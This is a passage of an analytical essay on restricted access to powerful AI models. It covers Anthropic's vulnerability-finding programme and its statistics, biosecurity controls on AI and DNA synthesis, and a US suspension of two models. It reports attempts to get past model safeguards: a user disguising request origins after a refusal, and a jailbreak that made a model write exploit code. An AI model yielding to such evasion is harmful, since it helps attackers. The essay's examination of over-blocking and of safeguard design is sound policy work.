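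The gap may exist partly because Anthropic reveals a flaw's details in the ledger only when the disclosure window closes. Anthropic generally waits 45 days after a patch before publishing technical details, under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026). Garrity suspects that Anthropic used AI to compile the ledger and didn't review it enough. Outsiders can't yet use the ledger to check most of the 629 patches.

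The choice of denominator also makes a large difference. The 12% above, which is 629 divided by the 5,087 reported findings, is a fairer measure of how maintainers are coping than the 0.6% from dividing 217 by 37,966. Most of those 37,966 are suspicions that no person has checked, and maintainers could not have fixed flaws that nobody had reported. The lower percentage does show how much work Anthropic has created and not yet finished.

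VulnCheck seems to misunderstand the duplicates, reading them as a sign that other people found the flaws first while Anthropic held them back. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. A finding that repeats an issue somebody else already knew about is counted as withdrawn.

Duplicate reports still take up maintainers' time. In early October, Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports directly to maintainers who asked for them in bulk. A month later its dashboard showed 3,225, because Anthropic had stopped counting duplicates and some withdrawn findings. So perhaps a third of the reports were repeats or mistakes.

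VulnCheck also found evidence of attackers exploiting only two of the 442 CVEs. One was in Ghost, a publishing program, and let anyone read a site's database without logging in. Garrity takes the low number as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. It could equally mean that people patched the flaws before attackers found them, which is the programme's aim, or that attacks have gone unnoticed. The ratio would be more informative if compared with the same ratio for flaws that people found without AI.

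Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer who writes about security, was also suspicious. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he welcomed the discoveries but complained that almost none had patches and that there was "something fishy about the data". He objected most to Anthropic withholding the details and asking people to trust it.

Poireault asked Anthropic about VulnCheck's analysis but had received no answer when he published *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). The company had already explained that it keeps unpatched flaws secret because publishing them would help attackers, so the public record lags behind what the models have found. It also says that human review limits how fast it can report flaws.

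The ledger partly addresses Schneier's complaint. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code computed from the full description. Changing even one letter of the description would change the code, so when Anthropic eventually publishes the details, anyone can check that it has not rewritten them. But a hash doesn't prove that the flaw is real or serious, and the ledger covers only the open-source scan. The public still has to trust Anthropic on the much larger numbers from Glasswing partners.

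### What maintainers receive

Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a free tool for transferring data that many other programs rely on. Garrity reported that in May Stenberg received five findings from Mythos: one vulnerability, one ordinary bug and three false alarms. By November he had received 45 reports from Anthropic, and he had decided on 25 of the 34 in VulnCheck's tally. Of those 25, he had confirmed six, about a quarter, as low-severity vulnerabilities and rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities.

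Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of findings are true positives seems to conflict with curl's experience because the two figures measure different things. Anthropic's figure covers only findings that an outside firm has reviewed, and it includes duplicates and real bugs that the maintainer will probably never fix, for example because they are in code that users hardly ever reach. A firm can confirm that a bug crashes a program without establishing whether an attacker could do damage with it, which is what a maintainer wants to know. Nearly two thirds of the findings that Anthropic had reported by November had gone directly to maintainers without outside review.

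Curl may also be an unusually hard case, since people have examined its code closely for many years and fewer serious flaws may remain. But maintainers of other projects also rated findings as less severe than the model did. Among findings rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers called only 51.3% that serious, according to Garrity's September analysis. A volunteer who trusted the model's ratings would often drop other work for a minor bug.

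Anthropic has responded to the backlog by giving maintainers more control and more money. In August it announced a $35 million fund for open-source security, and in October it introduced a scanner that lets maintainers request a scan and sort through the results themselves. The scanner avoids the queue for outside review, but it moves the checking from firms that Anthropic engages to maintainers who may be working in their spare time. That could be a good trade for a project with paid security staff, but it probably isn't for one with a single overworked volunteer.

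### Companies that repair their own code

Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, while Anthropic's own scanning found about 5,500 between April and October. More than 33,000 of the combined total had a high or critical rating. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) added that developers had released over 9,300 patches and that only 33 organisations had supplied the partner data.

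That is an average of about 3,900 flaws per organisation. Anthropic thinks the true total is at least five times higher, because it had around 200 partners and most are missing from the data. But the partners with the most flaws to report may have been the most likely to respond, in which case scaling up their figures would overestimate the total. The number of patches is about 7% of the number of flaws, but this is a poor measure of how many flaws partners have fixed, since one patch can repair several.

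Cloudflare, a partner that carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. Its staff considered the model's false-alarm rate better than human testers'. Anthropic's update doesn't include the number of bugs Cloudflare has repaired. Mozilla has the strongest result because it found and fixed 271 flaws and shipped the repairs in Firefox 150, which most users' browsers install automatically. Patch counts also leave out some benefits, such as one partner bank's use of Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

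Partners and volunteer-run projects are so different that it makes little sense to combine their results or use one to predict the other. Partners choose to scan their own code, pay engineers who know it, and can release a fix without negotiating with an outsider, while volunteers receive reports that somebody else decided to produce. Anthropic cites this difference to explain why customers of its Claude Security product fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks while the count of fixed open-source flaws stood at 97.

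Press reports have sometimes merged the two groups of flaws. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month* reported more than 10,000 serious flaws in 1,000 open-source projects, only 97 of them patched. But partners had found the 10,000 flaws in their own software, and the 97 patches came from Anthropic's separate scan.

### How long does the head start last?

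Restricting access to a model gives defenders a head start until attackers can obtain a comparable capability. The release of a comparable open-weight model would end that head start permanently. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks. Mythos Preview became available to partners on 7 April 2026, so on that estimate an open-weight equivalent would arrive between 7 August and 7 November. This projection is based on earlier models, so the gap for Mythos could be shorter or longer.

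Defenders can't use the whole period, because they also need time to act on what they find.

*Time to spare = time until attackers catch up − time to confirm, patch and install*

Suppose that confirming a flaw takes 14 days and patching it another 14, which is Anthropic's average for serious open-source flaws. Suppose also that users then have 45 days to install the patch, as Anthropic generally allows before it publishes technical details. The total is 73 days. The next table applies this timeline to a flaw that each group finds on its first day with the model.

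| Who got access | Date | Days to spare if attackers catch up on 7 August | Days to spare if they catch up on 7 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing's first partners | 7 April | 49 | 141 |
| About 150 more organisations | 2 June | −7 | 85 |
| Claude Security customers | 21 August | −87 | 5 |
| Security professionals in the three-tier programme | 6 October | −133 | −41 |

The first partners finish in time on either estimate. The organisations added in June finish in time only if open models are slow to catch up, and some probably started after the announcement because they first had to meet security requirements. Those admitted in October finish too late on either estimate, though they can still repair flaws before a particular attacker finds them.

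The result depends heavily on how long installation takes. If it takes 90 days instead of 45, the first partners have only four days to spare on the earlier date, and the June group is 52 days late.

Organisations without access can also benefit. A small hospital that uses Firefox got Mozilla's fixes without applying to Anthropic. It got no such help with an old records system whose maker wasn't a partner, or with a medical device that it can't update without the manufacturer. Anyone who relies on an open-source project also goes without this help while the project's report is still in Anthropic's queue.

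That queue has been growing. In June, Garrity estimated in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that working through the candidates at the pace of the first two months would take about 2.4 years. By Anthropic's counts, the pace has since slowed from about 27 reports a day to about 21, although the later figure leaves out duplicates, which the company has stopped counting. Between 22 May and 2 November, the number of candidates rose by 14,947 and the number reported by 3,491, or roughly four new candidates for each additional report. Many candidates will turn out not to be real flaws, but if a real one waits seven months for review, even the longer head start will have run out before its maintainer hears of it.

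Attackers may not have to wait for an open-weight model either. Defenders' head start lasted about two months against anyone who can get past the filters on Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5 released in June.

A patch can also help attackers. They can compare the old and new versions of a program, work out what the patch fixed, and attack people who have not yet installed it. In open-source projects, both versions are public. Attackers can do this with the tools they already have, so users need to install a patch before attackers exploit the flaw, whether or not anyone has built a model as capable as Mythos. Anthropic acknowledges that there are new risks in a period when flaws are found quickly but patched slowly. Software could be more dangerous for a few months even if it becomes safer in the long run.

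### Would a cheaper model have found the same flaws?

If attackers can find the same flaws with a model that anyone can buy, restricting Mythos protects people less than the head-start calculation implies. Anthropic concedes that many generally available models can already find large numbers of vulnerabilities, but says they can't find the most sophisticated ones or exploit flaws as effectively. The Claude Security customers who fixed 2,100 flaws used Claude Opus 4.7, which was on general sale.

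There is also some evidence that others found the same flaws as Mythos. The security company AISLE found a vulnerability in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it. By September Garrity had found 18 flaws in the ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them. People may have found some of these without AI, but the cases show that Mythos was not the only way to find them.

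Schneier goes further and says it is "just not true" that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He gives no test results, and the published evidence leans against him. The UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated multi-step attacks. Mozilla found more than ten times as many flaws with it as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla's engineers may have searched harder or had better methods the second time, which weakens the comparison. But the earlier search should have removed the easier flaws, which makes the increase more impressive.

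Even a much better model may do little to make software safer if maintainers can't fix flaws as fast as existing models find them. For example, if a project could fix only 20 flaws a month, it would fix 20 whether a public model found 50 or Mythos found 80. Mythos would then improve safety more than the public model only if it helped maintainers choose more dangerous flaws to fix, which is harder because it tends to overrate severity.

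A proper test of Mythos would randomly assign several hundred similar open-source projects to a Mythos scan, a scan with the best public model, or the testing they already do. All three groups would get the same budget, and reviewers would not know which method had produced a finding. Researchers would then record the number of distinct confirmed flaws, the number of patches, the share of users running the fixed version after 90 days, and the number of attacks over the following year. Anthropic can't have every project's findings reviewed at once, so choosing the order at random would put maintainers at little disadvantage.

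The effect of the restriction itself is harder to test, because the same release policy applies everywhere at any given time. The closest substitute would be to compare attacks on software whose makers got access in April with attacks on similar software whose makers got it in October. That comparison would currently be misleading, because Anthropic picked its first partners for the importance of their software, and many of them already had large security teams. They would probably have done better than the October group even without Mythos. Anthropic could have avoided this problem by filling some of the 150 places in June by lottery among equally qualified organisations. Those that missed out would have been a fair comparison group.

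## Can supervised access work for biology?

Supervised access can make biological misuse harder, but it has to prevent more of the harm in advance than it does with software, because protecting people against a disease takes much longer than fixing a program. Most users' browsers installed Mozilla's repairs to Firefox automatically, but people have to be vaccinated individually, and only after a vaccine has been developed. Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus that causes Covid-19 in January 2020, and Britain approved its first vaccine that December. That was faster than for any previous vaccine, but vaccinating half the world's people took about another year. There is still no vaccine against HIV, which scientists identified in 1983.

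A head start helps defenders less in biology than in software. A software company that gets a model four months before attackers do can look for flaws in its own code and fix them. A vaccine maker with the same four months may not know which disease to prepare for. It can still work on general defences, such as faster tests and quicker ways of making vaccines, which also help against natural epidemics.

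The people who could do the most good are also harder to reach in biology. Anthropic started Project Glasswing with about 50 organisations whose software much of the world relies on. But the useful work in biology is spread over thousands of university groups, hospitals and small companies, so no 50 organisations do most of it. Many of these places have a handful of staff and no security department.

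Misuse is easier to prevent in biology in one respect, because a person who gets dangerous advice from a model still has to obtain materials and make experiments work. The United States was checking who could get dangerous microbes, and DNA companies were checking customers' orders, well before today's chatbots existed.

### Registering laboratories

The United States began controlling transfers of dangerous microbes in the 1990s, after a man with extremist ties ordered plague bacteria by mail. Letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001, and Congress then extended the controls to everyone who possesses or uses such microbes. The Federal Select Agent Program now covers about 60 microbes and toxins, known as select agents.

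A laboratory that wants to work with a regulated biological agent must register with the government, appoint an official responsible for compliance, and write plans for security, safety and emergencies. The FBI checks everyone who will have access against criminal, immigration and terrorism records, and repeats the check every few years. Inspectors visit the laboratories, which must report any theft, loss or release. For the most dangerous agents, employers must also keep assessing whether their staff are trustworthy.

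The government has used its power to withdraw permission. In 2007 it stopped select agent research at Texas A&M University, which had failed to report that staff had been infected or exposed. The university later paid a $1 million fine.

Registration and background checks could not prevent some failures. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at an Army laboratory, had sent the 2001 letters. He died in 2008 before trial, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone was not enough to determine where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker was an expert with a legitimate reason to handle anthrax, and he kept his access for years under the new background checks. In 2015 the Army found that one of its registered laboratories had for years been sending out live anthrax that staff thought they had killed. Nearly 200 laboratories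 had received samples.

Nuclear-style accounting doesn't help much in biology. An inspector can count the fuel assemblies in a reactor, but microbes multiply, so a thief can take a trace, grow more from it, and leave every vial on the shelf. Undeclared stocks are also a problem, as they were in Iraq. In 2014 a government scientist cleaning out a storage room in Maryland found six forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s.

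The rules also made research more expensive. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University counted papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after the 2002 law. The total rose because the government was spending much more, but each paper cost roughly two to five times as much in research funding. Part of the extra cost probably came from the increase in spending rather than the rules, because new laboratories take years to produce papers. Some foreign organisations also stopped working with American partners.

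Nobody is known to have carried out an attack with a microbe stolen from a registered American laboratory since the stricter rules took effect. This is weak evidence that the programme works, because such attacks were very rare before it.

### Checking orders for DNA

Gene-synthesis companies make DNA to order. A researcher sends a sequence as text and receives the DNA by post, which saves weeks of work on a vaccine or a cancer drug. The same service could also let someone avoid having to get a controlled microbe from a registered laboratory.

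Companies that screen DNA orders check that the customer is who they claim to be and has a legitimate use for the DNA, and they compare the sequence with databases of dangerous organisms. If software flags an order, a specialist reviews it and may ask the customer to explain the project. The company can then refuse to ship. This is supervised access at the point of sale, with no monitoring afterwards.

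Leading firms formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common screening protocol before the government issued guidance for their industry, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. But firms outside the consortium can save money and deliver sooner by skipping the screening. Free screening software exists, though a small provider still needs someone who can judge what it flags.

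Published tests show large gaps in screening. In a test that the FBI knew about, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology placed orders that good screening should have stopped, and 36 of 38 providers filled them. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft reported that screening software missed some harmful proteins that AI had redesigned. After developers updated the software, it caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. Updates can therefore improve screening, but only at companies that install them.

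American policy has moved towards compulsory screening and then back. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces the policy from voluntary government guidance in 2010 to funding requirements under President Biden. Under the 2024 framework, scientists with federal life-science funding had to buy synthetic DNA only from providers that screened. The framework also covered benchtop machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. Manufacturers were expected to build screening into these machines, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. The definition of a worrying sequence was due to widen in October 2026 to include some sequences from organisms that the government does not regulate.

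In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the 2024 federal framework for nucleic acid synthesis screening. The health department has promised to update its page, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, once a new version is available. In June 2026 scientists, security experts and former White House officials published a letter calling for mandatory screening and record-keeping. Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News (GEN) covered it in *Open Letter* (2026).

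A screening law would cover customers without federal grants, whom the 2024 framework left out. AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* argues that such a law would also help careful firms, because rivals that refused to screen would lose access to the world's largest market. This is plausible for sales within the United States, but a customer elsewhere could still order from a company in a country without such a law.

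### How life scientists get the strongest models

OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict biology more tightly than most subjects and offer vetted researchers a way around the restrictions. OpenAI has several routes, one of which uses a separate model.

| Route | Who can apply | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Trusted Access for Biology Research | Vetted organisations | OpenAI's general models for legitimate biology |
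| OpenAI: GPT-Rosalind | Eligible organisations worldwide | A model specialised in the life sciences |
| OpenAI: Special Access Program | Selected institutions with a service agreement | Services with fewer restrictions |
| OpenAI: Rosalind Biodefense | Vetted developers of biosecurity tools | Sponsored access to GPT-Rosalind |
| Anthropic: Life Sciences Verification Program | Life-science professionals | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards |

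When OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind in April 2026, it gave access only to selected business customers. They had to be doing legitimate research aimed at improving human health and to have strong security and governance, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). In September, OpenAI opened the model to eligible organisations worldwide, according to an update to its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). Organisations that need only the general models can use the simpler route described in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, where applicants supply details of their organisation and planned work.

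In May, OpenAI started the biodefence scheme and offered federal agencies early access (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense*). The scheme is the closest thing in biology to Glasswing, because OpenAI uses it to seek out people who will build defences.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a block that sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model. In August, it narrowed the block so that Fable could help a patient interpret a blood test or a student revise for an exam (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so Fable is not yet usable for professional biology or drug development, according to Anthropic.

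Professionals are meant to use Mythos instead. Anthropic set up its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the first participants had enrolled by September, when only a set of American organisations could use Mythos 5.1. Researchers can now apply for the newer Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says the company keeps users' data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. Some cybersecurity customers can avoid this for now, but Anthropic mentions no similar exception for biologists, who may worry about storing an unpatented drug design on someone else's servers.

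Britain has set up a more public arrangement, an AI Biosecurity Lab, to speed up medical research and keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The government is contributing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Google DeepMind plans to offer trusted access to its Gemini and specialised science models.

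### Honest credentials and worrying projects

A security tester who has the owner's permission to attack a server is usually doing legitimate work. In biology, however, a scientist whose identity and affiliation have been verified may still propose an experiment that other scientists consider too dangerous for anyone to do.

Anthropic described five such cases from late 2025 to mid-2026 in a threat report, covered in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026). One user, affiliated with a military research institute, asked for help with a grant application for work that could have made a virus more dangerous. Claude refused, and the user tried to reach less restricted models by disguising where the requests came from.

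Anthropic banned accounts and limited some suspicious users to older models. But it did not claim to know what all these people intended, and it withheld their names partly because exposure could harm legitimate research. The headline of Leong's article overstates the evidence he reports. Vaccine research and weapons research can use the same methods, and according to Anthropic, people seldom ask a model outright for a weapon.

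A programme for biologists therefore has to judge projects as well as people. Universities already have biosafety committees that review risky experiments, and an AI company could ask for a committee's approval before lifting a restriction. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* considers biosafety and security controls, among other things. Requiring committee approval favours large institutions, since a three-person start-up may not have a committee. Even a good committee reviews a plan before the work begins, but a researcher talking to a model may change direction several times in an afternoon.

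### Specialised models

Many biological AI models, unlike chatbots, predict the shape of a protein or propose new DNA sequences. Academic groups often publish them for anyone to download, and they can be small enough to run on a laboratory's own computers. The research group Epoch AI surveyed 375 biological models in 2025 and found that only 3% had any safeguards.

In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American charity that also works on biological threats, proposes supervised access for the riskier tools. Developers would sort their tools by risk, leave harmless ones open, and reserve the tighter controls for the few that need them. Users of a restricted tool would send requests to a hosted copy and never receive the model file.

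Cost is the obvious obstacle. OpenAI can pay people to review applications, but a professor whose student wrote the model probably can't, and the student may leave next year. NTI recommends that funders offer cheap or free computing to developers who manage access properly, and pay for new hosting platforms where none exist. That would remove one reason for posting the model online, but many biologists would still want to modify a model and train it on their own data, which is harder to do through somebody else's server. NTI accepts that different groups of developers will have to adapt its framework.

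CEPI, an international body that funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, plans to use managed access for its own AI system. This would be one of several layers of protection, which also include secure data storage, guardrails on the models and possibly an automated agent that monitors the system for signs of danger. An approved user who turned out to be malicious would still face these other obstacles.

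### Restricting the training data

Developers can also try to keep a model from learning a dangerous skill. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, did this with Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from across the living world. Before training, its developers removed the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, but kept those that infect only bacteria. The finished model performed poorly on the excluded viruses, as intended, and the developers published it for anyone to download.

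Evo models remained useful for some work despite the exclusion. Scientists at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used them to help design 16 working viruses that infect and kill *E. coli* bacteria, which could lead to treatments for antibiotic-resistant infections. But the exclusion makes Evo 2 less useful to vaccine researchers who study human viruses, just as it does to would-be attackers.

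Later work found that further training can restore some of the missing ability, so the exclusion is less durable than it first appeared.

Users can modify a model file once they download it, a weakness of releasing the file that Shevlane identified. This suggests controlling the data as well as the model. Axios reported that over 100 scientists from several countries want stricter limits on AI developers' use of sensitive biological data for training. One proposal sorts data into five levels by how much each kind is likely to add to a model's dangerous abilities. Most biological data would stay open. Researchers would need approval for data at the higher levels, and might have to analyse the most sensitive sets inside a secure computer system without taking a copy.

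The proposal's advantage is that it restricts very little. A cancer researcher would probably never notice it, whereas the classifiers on a chatbot affect anyone who asks about biology. Early tests also suggest that data on human pathogens helps a model with the tasks that cause concern. But these controls work best on unpublished data. Scientists have shared virus genomes openly for decades, partly so that countries can track epidemics, and nobody can recall the copies. Someone would also have to decide where each new data set belongs, and a government might err toward classifying too much.

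### The laboratory trial

These restrictions all assume that AI can help someone do harm they could not otherwise do. The best direct test of this so far is Hong and colleagues' *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). In the study, 153 novices attempted real laboratory tasks that modelled parts of virus research. The researchers randomly chose who could use AI models and who had only the internet.

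The main outcome was whether a participant completed the core sequence of tasks. About four people did so with AI (5.2%) and about five without it (6.6%). The trial therefore gives no sign that AI helped novices to finish, but it could easily have missed a real effect, because so few people finished that a couple of successes either way would have reversed the result.

The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The biggest difference was in growing cells, a basic skill, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI could have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half. They did this analysis after the trial, which makes it more tentative than the main result.

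The width of that interval matters because laboratory work is a series of steps, so effects on each step compound. If AI multiplied the chance of success at each of five independent steps by 1.4, it would multiply the chance of completing all five by 1.4⁵, or about 5.4. A factor of 0.74 would reduce that chance by more than three quarters. Real steps are not independent, and the main outcome showed nothing like a fivefold gain, but the trial can't rule out an effect large enough to worry about.

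Tests done on a computer have given more alarming results. In a February 2026 paper discussed in Hindustan Times, Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues also compared novices using AI with novices using only the internet. Those with AI were about four times as accurate on biology tasks. Together, the two studies suggest that AI supplies knowledge more readily than practical skill, though they used different tasks and different people.

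Neither result settles how dangerous current models are. Hong's participants used models from mid-2025, and those available in late 2026 are much more capable. Anthropic says that Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could significantly help a malicious actor. The company ran those assessments itself, and in September it also judged that Mythos 5.1 did not reach the next risk tier in its safety policy. The trial also tested novices, whereas the people in Anthropic's five cases were researchers, who may need less practical help and know better what to ask. Nobody appears to have published a similar laboratory trial with 2026 models. One would be worth the cost, since companies now restrict the use of their models for a whole science based largely on written tests and their own judgement.

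### What refusals cost

Blocked questions are the most visible drawback of these restrictions. In Anthropic's own tests, its August update cut the number of biology requests that Fable passed to a weaker model by about 85%. This shows how much the first version overblocked. However, Anthropic did not publish the starting number or the share of the remaining diversions that are mistakes, so readers cannot tell how many legitimate biologists are still affected.

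Users whose requests are diverted still get an answer, but from a less capable model. How much they lose depends on the gap between the two models, which looks small in some areas. On a test of designing proteins that attach to a chosen target, Anthropic reports 85.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 82.6% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards switched off. On a general test of scientific research, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and Fable 5.2, the same model with stricter safeguards, scored 74.6%.

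These scores suggest that a biologist approved to use Opus with fewer restrictions might lose little by not having Mythos, at least for designing proteins. They also suggest that switching models would provide little protection by itself. If Opus is nearly as good, safety depends on Opus's own safeguards blocking the dangerous requests that Fable passes to it.

The benefits could be large. In Anthropic's tests, nearly half of Mythos 5.1's protein designs worked across 12 targets, compared with a typical 10% to 15%. But a protein that binds its target is only an early step towards a medicine. As of April 2026, according to Axios, no drug discovered or designed entirely by AI had completed the large final trials that regulators usually require. So blocking a question today may delay a treatment that was still ten years away.

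To compare the two sides, consider a hypothetical restriction that delays a new drug by two months. If the drug would save 1,000 lives a year, the delay leads to about 167 deaths. The same restriction also lowers the chance of an engineered epidemic that would kill ten million people.

*If the chance falls by 1 in 100,000: 10,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 100 lives saved on average*

*If the chance falls by 1 in 10,000: 10,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 1,000 lives saved on average*

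The restriction does more harm than good on the first estimate and much more good than harm on the second. Neither the Hong trial nor any other study can measure such a small probability well enough to show which estimate is closer. People who think an engineered pandemic could kill billions will accept many blocked questions, while people who doubt that AI adds much to what a textbook provides will accept very few.

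Vetted access makes that disagreement less important, because a company can block the public and still admit the team developing the drug. If approval takes the team a week instead of two months, the number of lives lost in the example falls from 167 to about 19, and the restriction is worth having on either estimate. This depends on the team being admitted, and OpenAI concedes that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction for some researchers". It limits its special programme to selected institutions that already have a contract with it.

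## Who decides which users are trusted, companies or governments?

In April 2026 Anthropic chose the first 50 or so organisations to use Mythos Preview, and no American law required it to ask the government's permission. By the end of June the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to switch off its two newest models and then approved a list of organisations that could regain access to one of them. Officials had also persuaded OpenAI to limit its next model to about 20 customers.

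### The order of 2 June

The government's new role began with an executive order that Donald Trump signed on 2 June. He had cancelled the signing of an earlier version on 21 May because he worried it would get in the way of America's lead over China. Earlier drafts reportedly gave the government 90 days with a new model before release. The final text gives it 30, which lawyers writing on Mondaq consider the most significant revision.

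Under section 3 of the order, which Magnolia Tribune printed in full, agencies led by the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and then work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will get the model early.

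Developers take part voluntarily, and section 3 of the text rules out using it to create a compulsory licence for AI models. The 30 days in the text come before release to the trusted partners, not before public release as news reports often said, so the public could wait longer.

The order contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* points out that the threshold for a covered model is also secret, so developers will have to ask officials whether their models meet it. The order also tells agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. Such organisations tend to struggle to pass a company's vetting. They still can't insist on access, because the order creates no rights that anyone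 can enforce in court.

The promise not to require licences also applies only to section 3. It did not limit the Commerce Department's powers under export law, which the department used ten days later.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June, and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. That Friday, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring it from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The ban applied inside the United States as well as abroad, and covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for every customer. The letter did not explain the security concern in detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

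The concern was a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud-computing backer, had found a way to make Fable identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model tested, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit.

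Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it was not alone in its view. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, who reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk beyond those that other public models pose. The administration's complaint was partly about Anthropic's behaviour. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that officials said Amazon had raised the problem and Anthropic had failed to respond seriously. If true, this is a reason to doubt Anthropic as a partner, but it doesn't make the jailbreak more dangerous.

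The shutdown also affected defenders. More than a hundred executives from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google asked the government to lift the ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. They argued that the ban had taken the best models away from the people who repair software.

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again, allowing organisations named in an annex to his letter to use Mythos 5 without a licence. The permission also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. The annex listed more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

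His letter did not restore access to Fable, the version with more safeguards. For a few days, listed organisations could use the version with fewer safeguards, while nobody could use Fable. This makes some sense if officials trusted the vetting of users more than the model safeguards. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
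|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Public | A small number of Glasswing partners | Not released |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers | Not released |
| 26 June | No customers | More than 100 approved US institutions | About 20 approved customers |
| 1 July | Public worldwide | Approved US institutions, with foreign partners still waiting | Limited preview |

Anthropic made several concessions. It trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests. It promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, computing power for tests, and quick warning of serious jailbreaks. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026), which is a much broader standard than whether a model helps people break into computers.

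### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department acted through an "is informed" letter, which lets it tell a single company that it needs a licence without issuing a public rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains why this use was new. An earlier rule, which the Trump administration had chosen not to enforce, covered a model's weights. The letter appears to treat the model itself as the controlled item, and using it over the internet as an export.

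In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had advised companies that letting a foreigner use software remotely is not an export if the foreigner receives no technology or source code. Someone who sends queries to Mythos never receives the model file. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests its sponsors thought existing law did not provide it.

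Mythos's reported abilities gave the department some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But the rule it cited is tied to specific countries such as China and Russia, and Mayer Brown found no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreigner.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. Export law exempts most of the department's decisions from the usual court review of government agencies, so a challenger generally has to argue that the department exceeded its legal powers, which is harder. Legion makes that argument, among others.

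When a model stays on its developer's servers, as Shevlane recommended, a government can also order the developer to withdraw it. In June, millions of people lost access within hours of such an order.

### OpenAI's 20 customers

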